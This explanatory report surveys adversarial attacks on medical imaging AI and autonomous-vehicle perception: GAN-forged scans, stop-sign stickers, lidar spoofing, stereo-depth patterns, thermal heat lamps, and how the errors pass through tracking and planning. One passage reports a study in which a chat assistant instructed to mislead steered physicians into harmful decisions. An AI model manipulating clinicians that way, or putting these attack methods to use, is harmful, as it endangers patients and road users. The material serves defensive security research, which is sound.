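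Slee mainly criticizes a safeguard proposed in the *Science* article. According to Ridley (2019), in *Are AI algorithms vulnerable to manipulation by users?*, the hospital would compute a short code, called a hash, from each image when it was captured. Anyone could later recompute the code to see whether the image had changed. Slee argues that this would block workarounds as well as fraud and reduce doctors to supervised data-entry clerks. Slee also thinks the proposal favors insurers because it treats doctors as the main suspects and neglects attacks by insurers.

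The objection is strong for billing codes. Crespin, too, notes that upcoding can be fraud in one case and an accurate record of a patient's illness in another. The objection is much weaker for pixel attacks. A caseworker who rephrases a client's circumstances still gives the system information about the client, but a pixel pattern carries no information about the mole, so even a well-meaning doctor who used one would be disabling the check rather than correcting it.

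Hashing also doesn't stop the doctor from recording a different diagnosis or appealing against a refusal, and it would expose an insurer who altered the image later. Slee's worry remains serious where an insurer pays only if the model agrees and makes appeals slow. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that a hash can't reveal a patch on the lens, because the patch changes the picture before capture.

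### Whether radiologists can spot a fake

Mirsky and colleagues changed the visible anatomy in lung scans, which pixel attacks leave alone, to deceive radiologists as well as software. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces fake images and another, trained against it, tries to tell them from real ones. Their program cut a small cube out of a scan, blanked its centre and filled the gap with new tissue that matched the surroundings. A version trained on large nodules added cancers, and one trained on tiny harmless nodules removed cancers.

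Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience then read 80 scans without knowing that 60 were fakes. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an added tumour and judged 94% of those with a removed tumour to be healthy. They said a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, which was some noise near a single removal.

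The researchers ran the same scans through lung-cancer software that had won a $1 million competition in 2017, and they write that it misdiagnosed every altered patient. But in their detailed counts for removals, the software still found cancer in 4 of the 30 patients, and the radiologists missed 90% rather than 94%.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones. Three radiologists each read five scans of each kind, so each percentage is based on only 15 readings. Crude forgeries were easier to catch. When a program pasted real tumours into ten healthy scans without blending them in, one of the radiologists identified all ten, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

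Adversarial training would do little against this kind of forgery, because a convincing fake tumour is a large change to the scan, and a good model should report it. The diagnosis would be wrong even if the model interpreted the forged scan perfectly.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, ran a larger test on 4,346 mammogram images from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had cancer confirmed by biopsy. They trained a diagnostic model on 80% of the data and used GANs to add cancerous tissue to healthy images or remove it from cancerous ones. On the unaltered test images, the model correctly identified 44 of 74 cancerous images and 319 of 364 healthy ones.

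The researchers forged versions of the images the model had classified correctly and counted how often its answer changed. It classified 42 of 44 images as negative after they removed the cancer (95.5%), and 209 of 319 as positive after they added it (65.5%). Overall, the forgeries changed the model's answer in 251 of 363 cases (69.1%). Removing cancer, the more dangerous change, succeeded more often, probably in part because the model already tended to give negative answers. It had missed 30 of the 74 cancerous images before anyone altered them.

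Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether images were real or forged. They started with 436 images, half of them forged. Next they studied 100 pairs of real and forged images, each with a third image showing the difference, and then judged 440 new images, again half forged.

| Years in breast imaging | Fakes spotted before training | Fakes spotted after training | Real images recognised before training | Real images recognised after training |
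|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Training clearly helped only the radiologist with 12 years of experience. The one with 13 years caught more fakes after training but recognised fewer than half of the real images, which suggests greater suspicion rather than better judgement. The most senior radiologist caught the fewest fakes in the first round, so long experience didn't guarantee success.

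The test was harder than clinical work in some ways and easier in others. Zhou and colleagues shrank the images to make them easier to generate, and asked readers only whether they were genuine, not what they showed. In a clinic, a radiologist could compare a suspicious image with the patient's earlier scans and notes, but wouldn't be looking for forgeries, which would be rare. The best reader in the first round caught 71% of fakes and wrongly rejected 6% of real images. At those rates, if one mammogram in 10,000 were fake, that reader would have a 71% chance of catching it but would also reject about 600 real ones.

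### The doctor as a safeguard

Zhou and colleagues point out that a pixel attack ought to be easier for a doctor to catch, because the image still shows the true condition and only the model's answer is wrong. This holds only if the doctor examines the image and trusts their own reading over the model's.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes two experiments close to this situation, in which researchers gave doctors sound patient data and deliberately wrong AI advice. The 44 physicians in a Lahore trial had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's answers. Those who received wrong suggestions in three of six cases averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, against 84.9% for those who received only accurate ones. In an American study of 457 clinicians, systematically biased predictions lowered diagnostic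 accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from their unaided level. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had used did little to help.

Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (October 2026) reported a much larger effect in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, but they tested a hostile assistant, not an evasion attack. They instructed a conversational model to steer doctors toward harmful decisions, without altering patients' data to fool it, and compared it with the same model instructed to steer doctors toward correct ones. The 225 physicians, from 42 countries, worked on cases from their own field, neurocritical care (intensive care for brain injury and disease), and each used both versions without knowing it.

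Physicians' decisions were harmful 2% of the time with the helpful version of the assistant and 49% of the time with the hostile version, while the share of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. With the hostile version, 190 physicians made at least one harmful decision, and 141 of them reported nothing unusual about the assistant. Only two physicians suspected that it was systematically steering them. Greater experience did not clearly protect physicians.

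The 49% can't serve as an estimate for evasion attacks, because a classifier fooled by an altered scan gives a wrong answer but isn't instructed to argue for it over several exchanges. The experiment still undercuts the assumption that expertise and the authority to say no are enough to stop a wrong answer, since these physicians had both. Together with the trials that planted wrong advice, it shows that a clinician in the loop is a partial safeguard at best.

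Doctors may also have a legal reason to defer. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported in November on mock-jury research first published in 2025. More than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had dismissed the warning, 72.9% sided with the patient. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) puts the figure at just over 56% when the case involved no AI, and at half when the AI had missed the bleed too. For the lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had overruled the AI, compared with 65.2% when there was no AI, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

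This pressure discourages doctors from dismissing an alarm, so it helps an attacker who wants a healthy patient to look ill, as a fraudulent biller would, but it gives doctors no reason to ignore a tumour that the model has missed. The legal risk also remains hypothetical. An executive at a malpractice insurer told Medical Economics (2025) that no documented American malpractice case had yet centred on AI.

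Clinicians might defer less to the AI and face less legal risk if they read each scan both before and after seeing its suggestion. They defer more when they see the suggestion before forming their own view, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In a mock-jury experiment with 282 people, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. But a second reading takes time, and it doesn't help when the scan itself is a convincing forgery.

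### The lack of documented attacks

In 2019, as Ridley noted, the *Science* article reported that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind on medical AI. Later publications give little reason to think this has changed. Zhou and colleagues discuss possible motives but don't describe a real incident, and the prominent real cases in NIST's 2025 taxonomy come from outside medicine. But none of these works is an audit of hospital records, so they can't rule out that an attack has happened.

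An attack could easily escape notice. A missed cancer looks like an ordinary error, and the mammogram model made many such errors without interference. Mirsky and colleagues point out that hospital security policies mostly protect data privacy, so staff may never check whether someone has altered a scan. In billing fraud, the person best placed to report the alteration profits from it.

There may also be few cases of tampering to find, because criminals can already make money from stolen records, ransom demands and false billing codes. If a hospital doesn't store a digital signature or hash when it captures a scan, an investigator would have trouble telling an altered scan from a misread one.

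## How signs, patterns and light mislead a vehicle's sensors

An outsider usually has to get into a hospital's network to alter a patient's scan, but can mislead a car's sensors from the roadside with stickers, a projector or a laser, because the sensors measure whatever is in front of them. The main difficulty is making the attack work on a closed commercial system while the car is moving.

### Stickers on a stop sign

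The best-known attack on autonomous driving put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. To design the stickers, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues photographed the sign at different distances and angles and in different light, then searched for a single pattern that would fool a classifier in all the photographs (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). They limited the pattern to parts of the sign so that people would take it for graffiti.

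The researchers had trained the classifier themselves to distinguish 17 common American road signs, and it was 91% accurate on unaltered images. They photographed the stickered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres) and up to 60 degrees off centre, and the classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign every time. They then mounted a smartphone on a car, drove toward the sign at up to 20 mph (32 km/h) and tested every tenth frame of the video. The classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of those frames.

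This attacker had large advantages because the attack was white-box and the researchers cropped each image by hand to match the pictures they had used to compute the stickers. With rougher automatic cropping, the classifier still misread 90% of images, and it chose the intended speed limit in 70% of all images. Some successes were also narrow, such as one from 5 feet away at 45 degrees, where the classifier gave the speed limit a probability of 37% and the stop sign 31%. An earlier version of these signs failed to fool the detectors that Lu and colleagues tried, though Eykholt's group later reported that an improved method could fool a detector.

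Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to classify a sample of frames and use the majority result. An attack that works in 84.8% of frames would nearly always determine that result. But most of the commercial cars that researchers tested later don't seem to work this way.

### Four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They list five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs and one both, so there were five functions to attack.

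The researchers reproduced three published attacks that try to make a sign undetectable: a detector version of Eykholt's sticker method (RP2) and two later methods, SIB and FTE. They couldn't see inside the cars' software, so they computed each attack on two publicly available detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars. This gave 30 combinations of attack, detector and car function. They set up the altered signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons and drove toward them at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, three times for each combination.

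Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in every run, both by hiding the stop sign from the same car, and the other 28 always failed. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the papers introducing the attacks had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models. RP2 worked on the vulnerable car only when the researchers computed it on one of the two detectors, and SIB only when they computed it on the other. Neither hid a 25 mph speed limit sign from that car. FTE, which had fooled an unidentified commercial car in its original paper, failed on all four cars.

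Although the average success rate was low, a printed sticker hid the stop sign from the vulnerable car in all three trials. Wang and colleagues reported the problem to its manufacturer. Because the software is closed, they can only guess why this car was so easy to fool and why only its stop-sign function failed. New model designs may take a long time to reach commercial cars, and the manufacturer may tune its system separately for each type of sign.

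The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by all five brands, although they tested one model from each of four.

### How a car remembers a sign

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the failures. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory in every run. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for at most three seconds, so these cars apparently store the sign and its location and discard them only after passing that point.

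This memory makes a sign easier to fake, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember it. It also makes a sign harder to hide, because the attacker has to prevent every detection during the approach.

A simplified calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the camera takes 20 frames on the way to the sign, one detection is enough, and each frame is independent of the others. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of hiding it in all 20. A fake sign that fools the system in only 10% of frames has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of fooling it at least once. In practice, consecutive frames look much alike, so the system tends to get them right or wrong together. This makes hiding a sign somewhat easier than the 12% suggests, and faking one somewhat harder than the 88% suggests.

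Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning in their own measures of success, but with stretches of road in place of single frames:

success at hiding = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(m/n)

success at faking = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^(m/n)

The researchers divide the car's approach to the sign into n stretches, and f₁ to fₙ are the shares of frames where the attack works in each stretch. The car has m = d/(v × t) chances to memorise the sign, where d is the distance at which it normally starts to detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the shortest time it needs to memorise a sign.

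In a white-box RP2 attack, for example, the stickers hid the sign in nearly every frame from 20 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. The average over the whole approach was 56.8%. At 30 mph, however, a car that needs half a second to memorise a sign gets about 4.5 chances to do so over 30 metres, and the formula gives the attack a success rate of about 2%. Wang and colleagues averaged over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and memorising times of up to one second, and got 6.6%.

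| Hiding attack | White-box, average per frame | White-box, with memory | Transfer, average per frame | Transfer, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

SIB also has a version that fakes a sign, which looked weaker than the version that hides one when measured per frame. With memory taken into account, it succeeded far more often than the hiding version, at 87.6% as a white-box attack and 64.2% as a transfer attack. Wang and colleagues calculated these rates from tests on public models. They didn't try fake signs on the four cars, so the claim that commercial systems are easier to fool this way still needs a direct test.

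The success measure for hiding attacks probably understates the danger. It counts an attack as a failure if the car displays the stop sign at any time before passing it. But a car travelling at 30 mph needs well over 10 metres to stop, so it cannot stop in time if it first detects the sign 8 metres away. RP2 was weakest at these short distances.

Memory doesn't fully explain the results on the commercial cars either. The car that didn't remember stop signs resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while two attacks fooled a car that did. In those two cases, the stickers must have hidden the sign during the whole approach, which lasted more than 20 seconds at 5 mph, compared with less than four at 30 mph. The slow speed gave the cars many more chances to detect each sign, so the test may have made hiding a sign look harder than it would be on a road.

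### False and missing lidar points

A lidar times its laser pulses as they return from many directions and turns the results into a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of points. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) describes spoofing, in which an attacker sends laser pulses that the sensor registers as reflections of its own.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, first tried to fool the lidar software of Baidu's Apollo driving system by replaying laser signals to add false points. The software reported no obstacle, because a real vehicle reflects many more points over a much wider angle than their laser could add. They then used machine learning to find an arrangement of points that the software would detect as an obstacle. According to the survey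 *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), this created a false obstacle 2 to 8 metres in front of the car. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) gives the success rate as 75%.

Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, so an attacker can't time false returns to place points precisely. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, sending pulses in pairs with a changing gap and rejecting returns with the wrong gap. But an attacker who only wants to make an object disappear doesn't need to place points. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes high-frequency removal, an attack that sends pulses much faster than the lidar does. Nearly every measurement then picks up false returns, and the points that belonged to a pedestrian scatter at random.

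Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested this attack at road speeds in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025). Earlier physical tests had reached at most 5 km/h and 15 metres. Their roadside equipment located the lidar with an infrared camera from up to 110 metres away and used a motor to keep a laser aimed at it. A person drove the target car at 10 to 60 km/h on a private road toward a pedestrian who stood two metres to the side of the lane.

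At 60 km/h, with a recent lidar that lacked fingerprinting, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. That is the car's braking distance at this speed, not counting reaction time. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres, so the laser caused the failure.

The results were weaker on a lidar with fingerprinting, even though the researchers used a stronger attack timed to the sensor's scan. The attack hid the pedestrian every time beyond 40 metres, but only 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. Even without an attack, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at that closer range, so the laser may have made little difference there. Sato and colleagues mainly blame their receiver, which often failed to pick up the lidar's pulses, and they expect better equipment to solve the problem.

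They also attacked a small vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle crashed at 5 km/h into an inflatable car that the attack had hidden. In another test, they added a wall of false points, and the vehicle, travelling at 15 km/h, stopped in front of it. Both tests used an older lidar with a predictable scan, so no single test combined high speed, a current lidar and software in control of the vehicle. Sato and colleagues think a crash at higher speed is very likely feasible, and the results with the human driver support this for lidars without fingerprinting. Robotaxi companies may have defences that these tests didn't cover.

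The equipment was costly and worked only on a straight, flat road with a lidar at a known height. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) still describes spoofing as hard to sustain against moving vehicles, because the attacker has to aim precisely, match the lidar's timing and keep the laser on the sensor. High-frequency removal avoids only the timing problem.

Other recent attacks mislead a vehicle about its own position, which it can estimate by comparing successive point clouds. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), false points caused severe errors in nearly 100% of trials with three positioning programs, though on an older sensor mounted on a rig like a small robot. *MirrorDrift* (2026) achieved a similar effect without a laser, using an ordinary flat mirror that turned back and forth. Its reflections shifted the estimated position by up to 6.03 metres, even on a latest-generation lidar with protection against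 spoofing. Defences based on timing and fingerprints don't work against this attack, because the mirror returns the lidar's own pulses. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that electromagnetic interference can also alter a lidar's output without any light.

### Stripes that change distance

Stereo cameras are a cheaper way to measure distance. They take two pictures from slightly different positions, and software works out how far each object has shifted between them. Near objects shift more than distant ones:

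distance = (focal length × distance between the lenses) / shift

To measure the shift, the software must find the same spot in both pictures. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeating patterns interfere with this. On a striped surface, each stripe looks like its neighbours, so several shifts fit the pictures almost equally well.

If the numerator of the formula is 84 for a hypothetical camera, with the shift in pixels and the distance in metres, a car 12 metres ahead shifts by 7 pixels. If the back of the car has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels in the picture, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour and measure a shift of 11 or 3 pixels instead. It would then place the car 7.6 or 28 metres away. The error is larger when the car is placed too far away because the formula divides by the shift.

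In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can control this error. They used simple repeating patterns to make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer to a commercial ZED2 camera. They found the same weakness in two conventional matching programs, three neural networks and a system that combines stereo images with lidar. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving system. In simulation, the attack could work at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

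The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it look closer than it was. The reported road test demonstrated only needless braking, which can cause a collision from behind. Making an obstacle seem farther away is probably more dangerous, because the car may brake too late.

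This result seems to conflict with an earlier one in *DepthVanish*, where a patch with a simple repeated pattern hardly changed the measured distance (7.1 metres for a true distance of 7) and the researchers had to optimise a more complex pattern. The two findings may be compatible. Repetition creates several plausible matches, but the correct one is still among them, so something else must make the software choose a wrong one. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to how cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, which could have that effect when the pattern has the right spacing.

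An attacker with access to the camera can tamper with its lens instead of putting a pattern on the obstacle. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers placed a scratched glass cover over one lens of a commercial stereo camera. Part of the scene then appeared as a false surface much closer to the camera, even though the other lens had a clear view.

### A heat lamp beside the road

Thermal cameras detect heat rather than visible light, and some developers of robotaxis and self-driving trucks use them to find pedestrians at night or in fog. In *The Heat is On* (2026), Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues misled such cameras with a cheap ceramic lamp, sold for keeping reptiles warm, that reaches 240°C but gives off no visible light.

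A thermal camera adjusts its contrast so that people stand out. A very hot object in view can disrupt this adjustment and make a pedestrian fade into the background. Researchers drove a car with three cameras at 40 km/h toward a pedestrian beside a hot lamp. Three object detectors missed the pedestrian in 100% of images from one camera, 93% to 100% from another and 43% to 78% from the third. In some stationary tests of the worst-affected camera, the researchers set the contrast adjustment to imitate a scene with widely varying temperatures, which made it easier to disrupt.

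The lamp can also create a pedestrian who isn't there. Automotive thermal cameras recalibrate themselves every few minutes. When the researchers placed a lamp with a human outline in front of a camera before it recalibrated, a faint figure remained in the images after the lamp was gone. With the car moving at 40 km/h, even the least affected detector reported a pedestrian in about 92%, 84% and 55% of images from the three cameras. The lamp had to stay within three metres of the camera for 5 seconds to a minute at night, and longer by day. An attacker could do that at a traffic light, but hardly on an open road.

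Combining thermal and ordinary images gave uneven protection. Two models that use both scored at least 0.94 out of 1 at detecting pedestrians when not under attack. Simulated attacks lowered one model's score by 0.31 and the other's by 0.80.

### Attacks that bypass the model

The sticker attacks target what a neural network has learned, so the attacker needs the network or a good substitute for it, but an attacker can carry out many of the attacks on distance and heat sensors without either.

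| Attack | Equipment and access | Knowledge of the target | Does the attacker compute it against a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a sign (Eykholt and colleagues) | Printed stickers, access to the sign | The model or a substitute | Yes |
| Removing lidar points (Sato and colleagues) | Laser, infrared camera and motorised mount at the roadside | Height of the lidar, and its scan timing if it uses fingerprinting | No, though a neural network helps with aiming |
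| Turning mirror (*MirrorDrift*) | Ordinary mirror and a motor | Suitable position and angle for the mirror | No |
| Repeating pattern (*Illusion of Depth*) | Projected or printed pattern on an obstacle | Probably the camera's geometry, to control the error | No |
| Scratched cover (*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*) | Access to the camera | The model, in some versions | Only in some versions |
| Heat lamp (*The Heat is On*) | Cheap lamp near the road or the car | Camera settings from a data sheet | No |

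Adversarial training can do little against an attack that removes information before it reaches the model. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes a jammed point cloud as nearly random noise, with no structure left to recover the scene from. Adversarial training also doesn't apply when there is no model to train. In the crash test by Sato and colleagues, the driving software found obstacles by grouping nearby points, and conventional stereo programs calculate distance without a learned model.

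Carmakers can instead protect the signal before the model receives it. The defence in *Neural Reconstruction* uses the lidar's full returning light signal, which contains more information than the points computed from it. For stereo cameras, Bhupathiraju and colleagues use similarity scores to detect when several matches fit almost equally well, so the software can suppress the wrong distance. In the thermal study, the researchers changed the contrast adjustment to ignore sudden spikes of heat, and a detector then found a pedestrian beside the lamp in 96% to 100% of images.

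A car can also respond safely without recovering the lost data. Sato and colleagues note that a jammed lidar produces a distinctive random scatter, which software should be able to recognise. They suggest the car then slow down, as a human driver would in poor visibility. This would prevent some collisions, but an attacker could still use a laser to hold up traffic.

Protecting the signal may reduce ordinary performance less than adversarial training does. On 565 thermal images with harmless heat sources such as sunlight, the new contrast adjustment produced pictures with an average similarity of 0.96 out of 1 to the usual ones. The evidence is limited because similar pictures don't guarantee equally good detection, and the researchers tested the defence against their original attack rather than one designed to defeat it.

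Carmakers have reason to adopt these defences even if attacks turn out to be rare, because similar errors can happen naturally. Sara Rampazzi, who led the stereo research, told the University of Florida that the same stereo errors can occur when, for example, a camera sees a fence with regular stripes. Sunlight and hot exhaust pipes can also leave false shapes in a thermal image. It is harder to make this case for defences against computed stickers.

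## When a perception error becomes an unsafe manoeuvre

A misread sign or a false distance does harm only if the car then brakes, steers or drives on because of it. The survey *SoK* (2022) found that 74.6% of the works it covers on driving attacks and defences tested only the component under attack, not the effect on the vehicle.

A wrong detection passes through tracking, sensor fusion, prediction and planning before it can affect the brakes. Each stage can absorb the error or make it worse.

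### Tracking can remove an error or prolong it

The tracking step follows each object from frame to frame, usually with a Kalman filter, which predicts the object's next position from its current position and speed, then corrects the prediction with the new detection. To keep out stray errors, the tracker starts a track only after several detections in a row and deletes it only after the object has been missing for much longer. For a camera that takes 30 frames per second, *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives typical settings of 6 frames to start a track and 60 to delete it.

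An attacker who wants to erase a tracked object must therefore fool the detector for 60 frames in a row, or two seconds. If frames were independent, an attack that worked on 98% of them would succeed in about 30% of attempts (0.98⁶⁰).

The same settings can also make a brief error persist. Jia and colleagues used a patch that moved the detector's box slightly to one side of the real car. The tracker accepted the shifted box as the same car, which gave the track a false sideways speed. By the time the patch stopped working, the track had drifted too far from the real car to be matched to it. The false track could last for two seconds, and creating a new track for the real car took six frames, or 0.2 seconds.

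The attack succeeded nearly every time on 20 recorded driving clips when it fooled three consecutive frames. Attacks that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time. The errors could make a parked car seem to pull out, or the car ahead seem to leave the lane, but the experiment used recordings, so no vehicle reacted to them.

Trackers also struggle when false objects appear in every frame. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) combined two older detectors with four trackers and attacked the detectors in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The attacks lowered a combined score for finding objects and following each one consistently from 53–56% to 15–17% with the weaker detector, and to 25–27% with the other.

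A single perturbation reused on every frame did less damage. It mostly produced false birds with one detector and false chairs with the other, and driving systems that track mainly vehicles often filter these out. Wu and colleagues measured object tracks rather than driving, so their scores don't show whether a car would have crashed.

### Two sensors can fail together

Lidar can correct a camera's mistake if it still detects the object, but an attacker may be able to fool both sensors. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), researchers placed an altered traffic cone in the path of a simulated car running Baidu's Apollo. Neither the camera software nor the lidar software detected the cone in any frame, and the car hit it in all 100 runs.

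Perception systems can also accept false objects. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so false lidar points in the same direction as a real car can seem to match the camera image. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), researchers added 65 false points at a time and moved them along a plausible path. The tracker was designed to reject unlikely jumps, but it accepted the false object and predicted a collision within about a second.

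### Prediction and planning

Prediction can enlarge an error because it extends each track into the future. If a track has a false sideways speed of one metre per second, the predicted position is two metres off after two seconds, which is enough to wrongly place the car inside or outside a lane.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) examined how such position errors affected braking in the CARLA simulator. The attacker falsified data that vehicles share with each other, which differs from ordinary evasion, but the later stages of the driving system had to handle the same kind of error. When the false data made a car in the next lane appear to be in the victim's lane, the victim braked on a clear road. When the data made a stopped car appear to be outside the lane, the victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs. In the worst run, it was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds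 left before impact.

A planner can sometimes recover once better information arrives, but only a closed-loop test, where the car's actions change what it sees next, can show this. *KG-ASG* (2026) studied staged dangerous traffic rather than altered images. Its attacks usually succeeded less often in closed loop than against recorded or predicted paths, because the car could brake, steer or change its timing.

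Which system looks safer can also depend on which of the two kinds of test is used. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that extra training on one set of staged scenes gave the DiffusionDrive planner its lowest collision rate on replayed recordings. In closed loop, however, it crashed in 38.8% of runs, slightly more than the 37.5% without the extra training.

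### A stopping-distance example

The distance a car needs to stop depends on its speed v, the delay t before it brakes and its deceleration a:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second), a car with a half-second delay travels 5.6 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 10.3 metres, so the car needs about 16 metres to stop.

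Suppose the car reacts only when an obstacle seems 16 metres away. An attack makes the obstacle seem 20 metres farther away than it is, the largest such error in the experiments with repeating patterns and stereo cameras. If the error persists, the obstacle still seems 20 metres away when the car hits it at 40 km/h without braking.

An error that lasts only half a second leaves the car 5.6 metres less room to stop, and the outcome depends on when the error happens and how much room the car normally keeps.

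| Timing of the half-second error | True distance when the error ends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It ends before the car is 16 metres away | More than 16 metres | The car stops in time |
| It starts at 16 metres, where the car should react | 10.3 metres | The car hits the obstacle at about 29 km/h |
| It starts at 22 metres, and the car normally reacts at that distance | 16.4 metres | The car stops just in time |

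Tracking could change these results. If the car was already tracking the obstacle, its software might reject a sudden 20-metre jump and continue with the predicted position, so a half-second error might have no effect. The software can't make this check if the attack is already working when the obstacle comes into view, because it has no earlier track to compare against.

The track-shifting attack is better suited to causing needless braking than to hiding a car. At 40 km/h, a vehicle travels 22 metres, more than its whole stopping distance, while a false car persists for two seconds, but only 2.2 metres while a real car is missing for 0.2 seconds.

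Weaker braking helps an attacker because the car has to detect the hazard from farther away to stop in time. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* simulated a car approaching an attacked stop sign at 35 mph (56 km/h). When the car braked at 3.4 m/s², it ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking settings and 50% with Autoware's. When it braked at 6 m/s², it never ran the sign.

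### What a detector's failure rate leaves out

The same study shows that an average success rate can mislead. Its most effective attack, RP2, hid the stop sign in 71.2% of frames, averaged over nine distance ranges, but never made the car run the sign at 25 mph. Five of the nine ranges were beyond 20 metres, where the detector couldn't find even an unaltered sign. A sign without stickers would have been missed in about 66% of frames by the same measure.

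The researchers then redesigned the attacks for the distances between where the car can first detect the sign and where it must start braking. One redesigned attack, on a different detector, hid the sign in only 62.3% of frames on average, but the car ran the sign in all ten runs at 35 mph and eight of ten at 30 mph. At 25 mph, even a further improved version succeeded only once in ten runs. A slower car can brake later, so it gets more chances to detect the sign at close range, where the attack is weakest.

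Stop signs may not be typical either. A patterned T-shirt designed to hide a pedestrian caused collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and in 82% after a redesign.

The simulation may have understated the danger because it removed detections at random, though at rates measured from real video. Real misses tend to come in clusters, and a tracker drops an object after a long cluster. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes a lack of research into why some attacks on a model never cause the whole vehicle to fail.

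### Attacks on end-to-end driving agents

An end-to-end driving system uses a jointly trained network to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two such systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a single 1,130-metre CARLA route with heavy traffic. Both systems use cameras and lidar, but the attacks targeted only the camera images.

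The simulations included three black-box attacks: blur from sound waves that disturb a camera's stabiliser, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, and small digital changes that create ghost objects. The driving score was the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. The factor was 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

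| System and attack | Route completed | Collisions | Red lights run | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, no attack | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Transfuser, blur in every frame | 64.8% | 11 | 3 | 0.13 |
| Transfuser, blur in every 11th frame | 100% | 2 | 0 | 36 |
| Transfuser, strong interference in every frame | 0.26% | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Interfuser, no attack | 74.2% | 0 | 0 | 74.2 |
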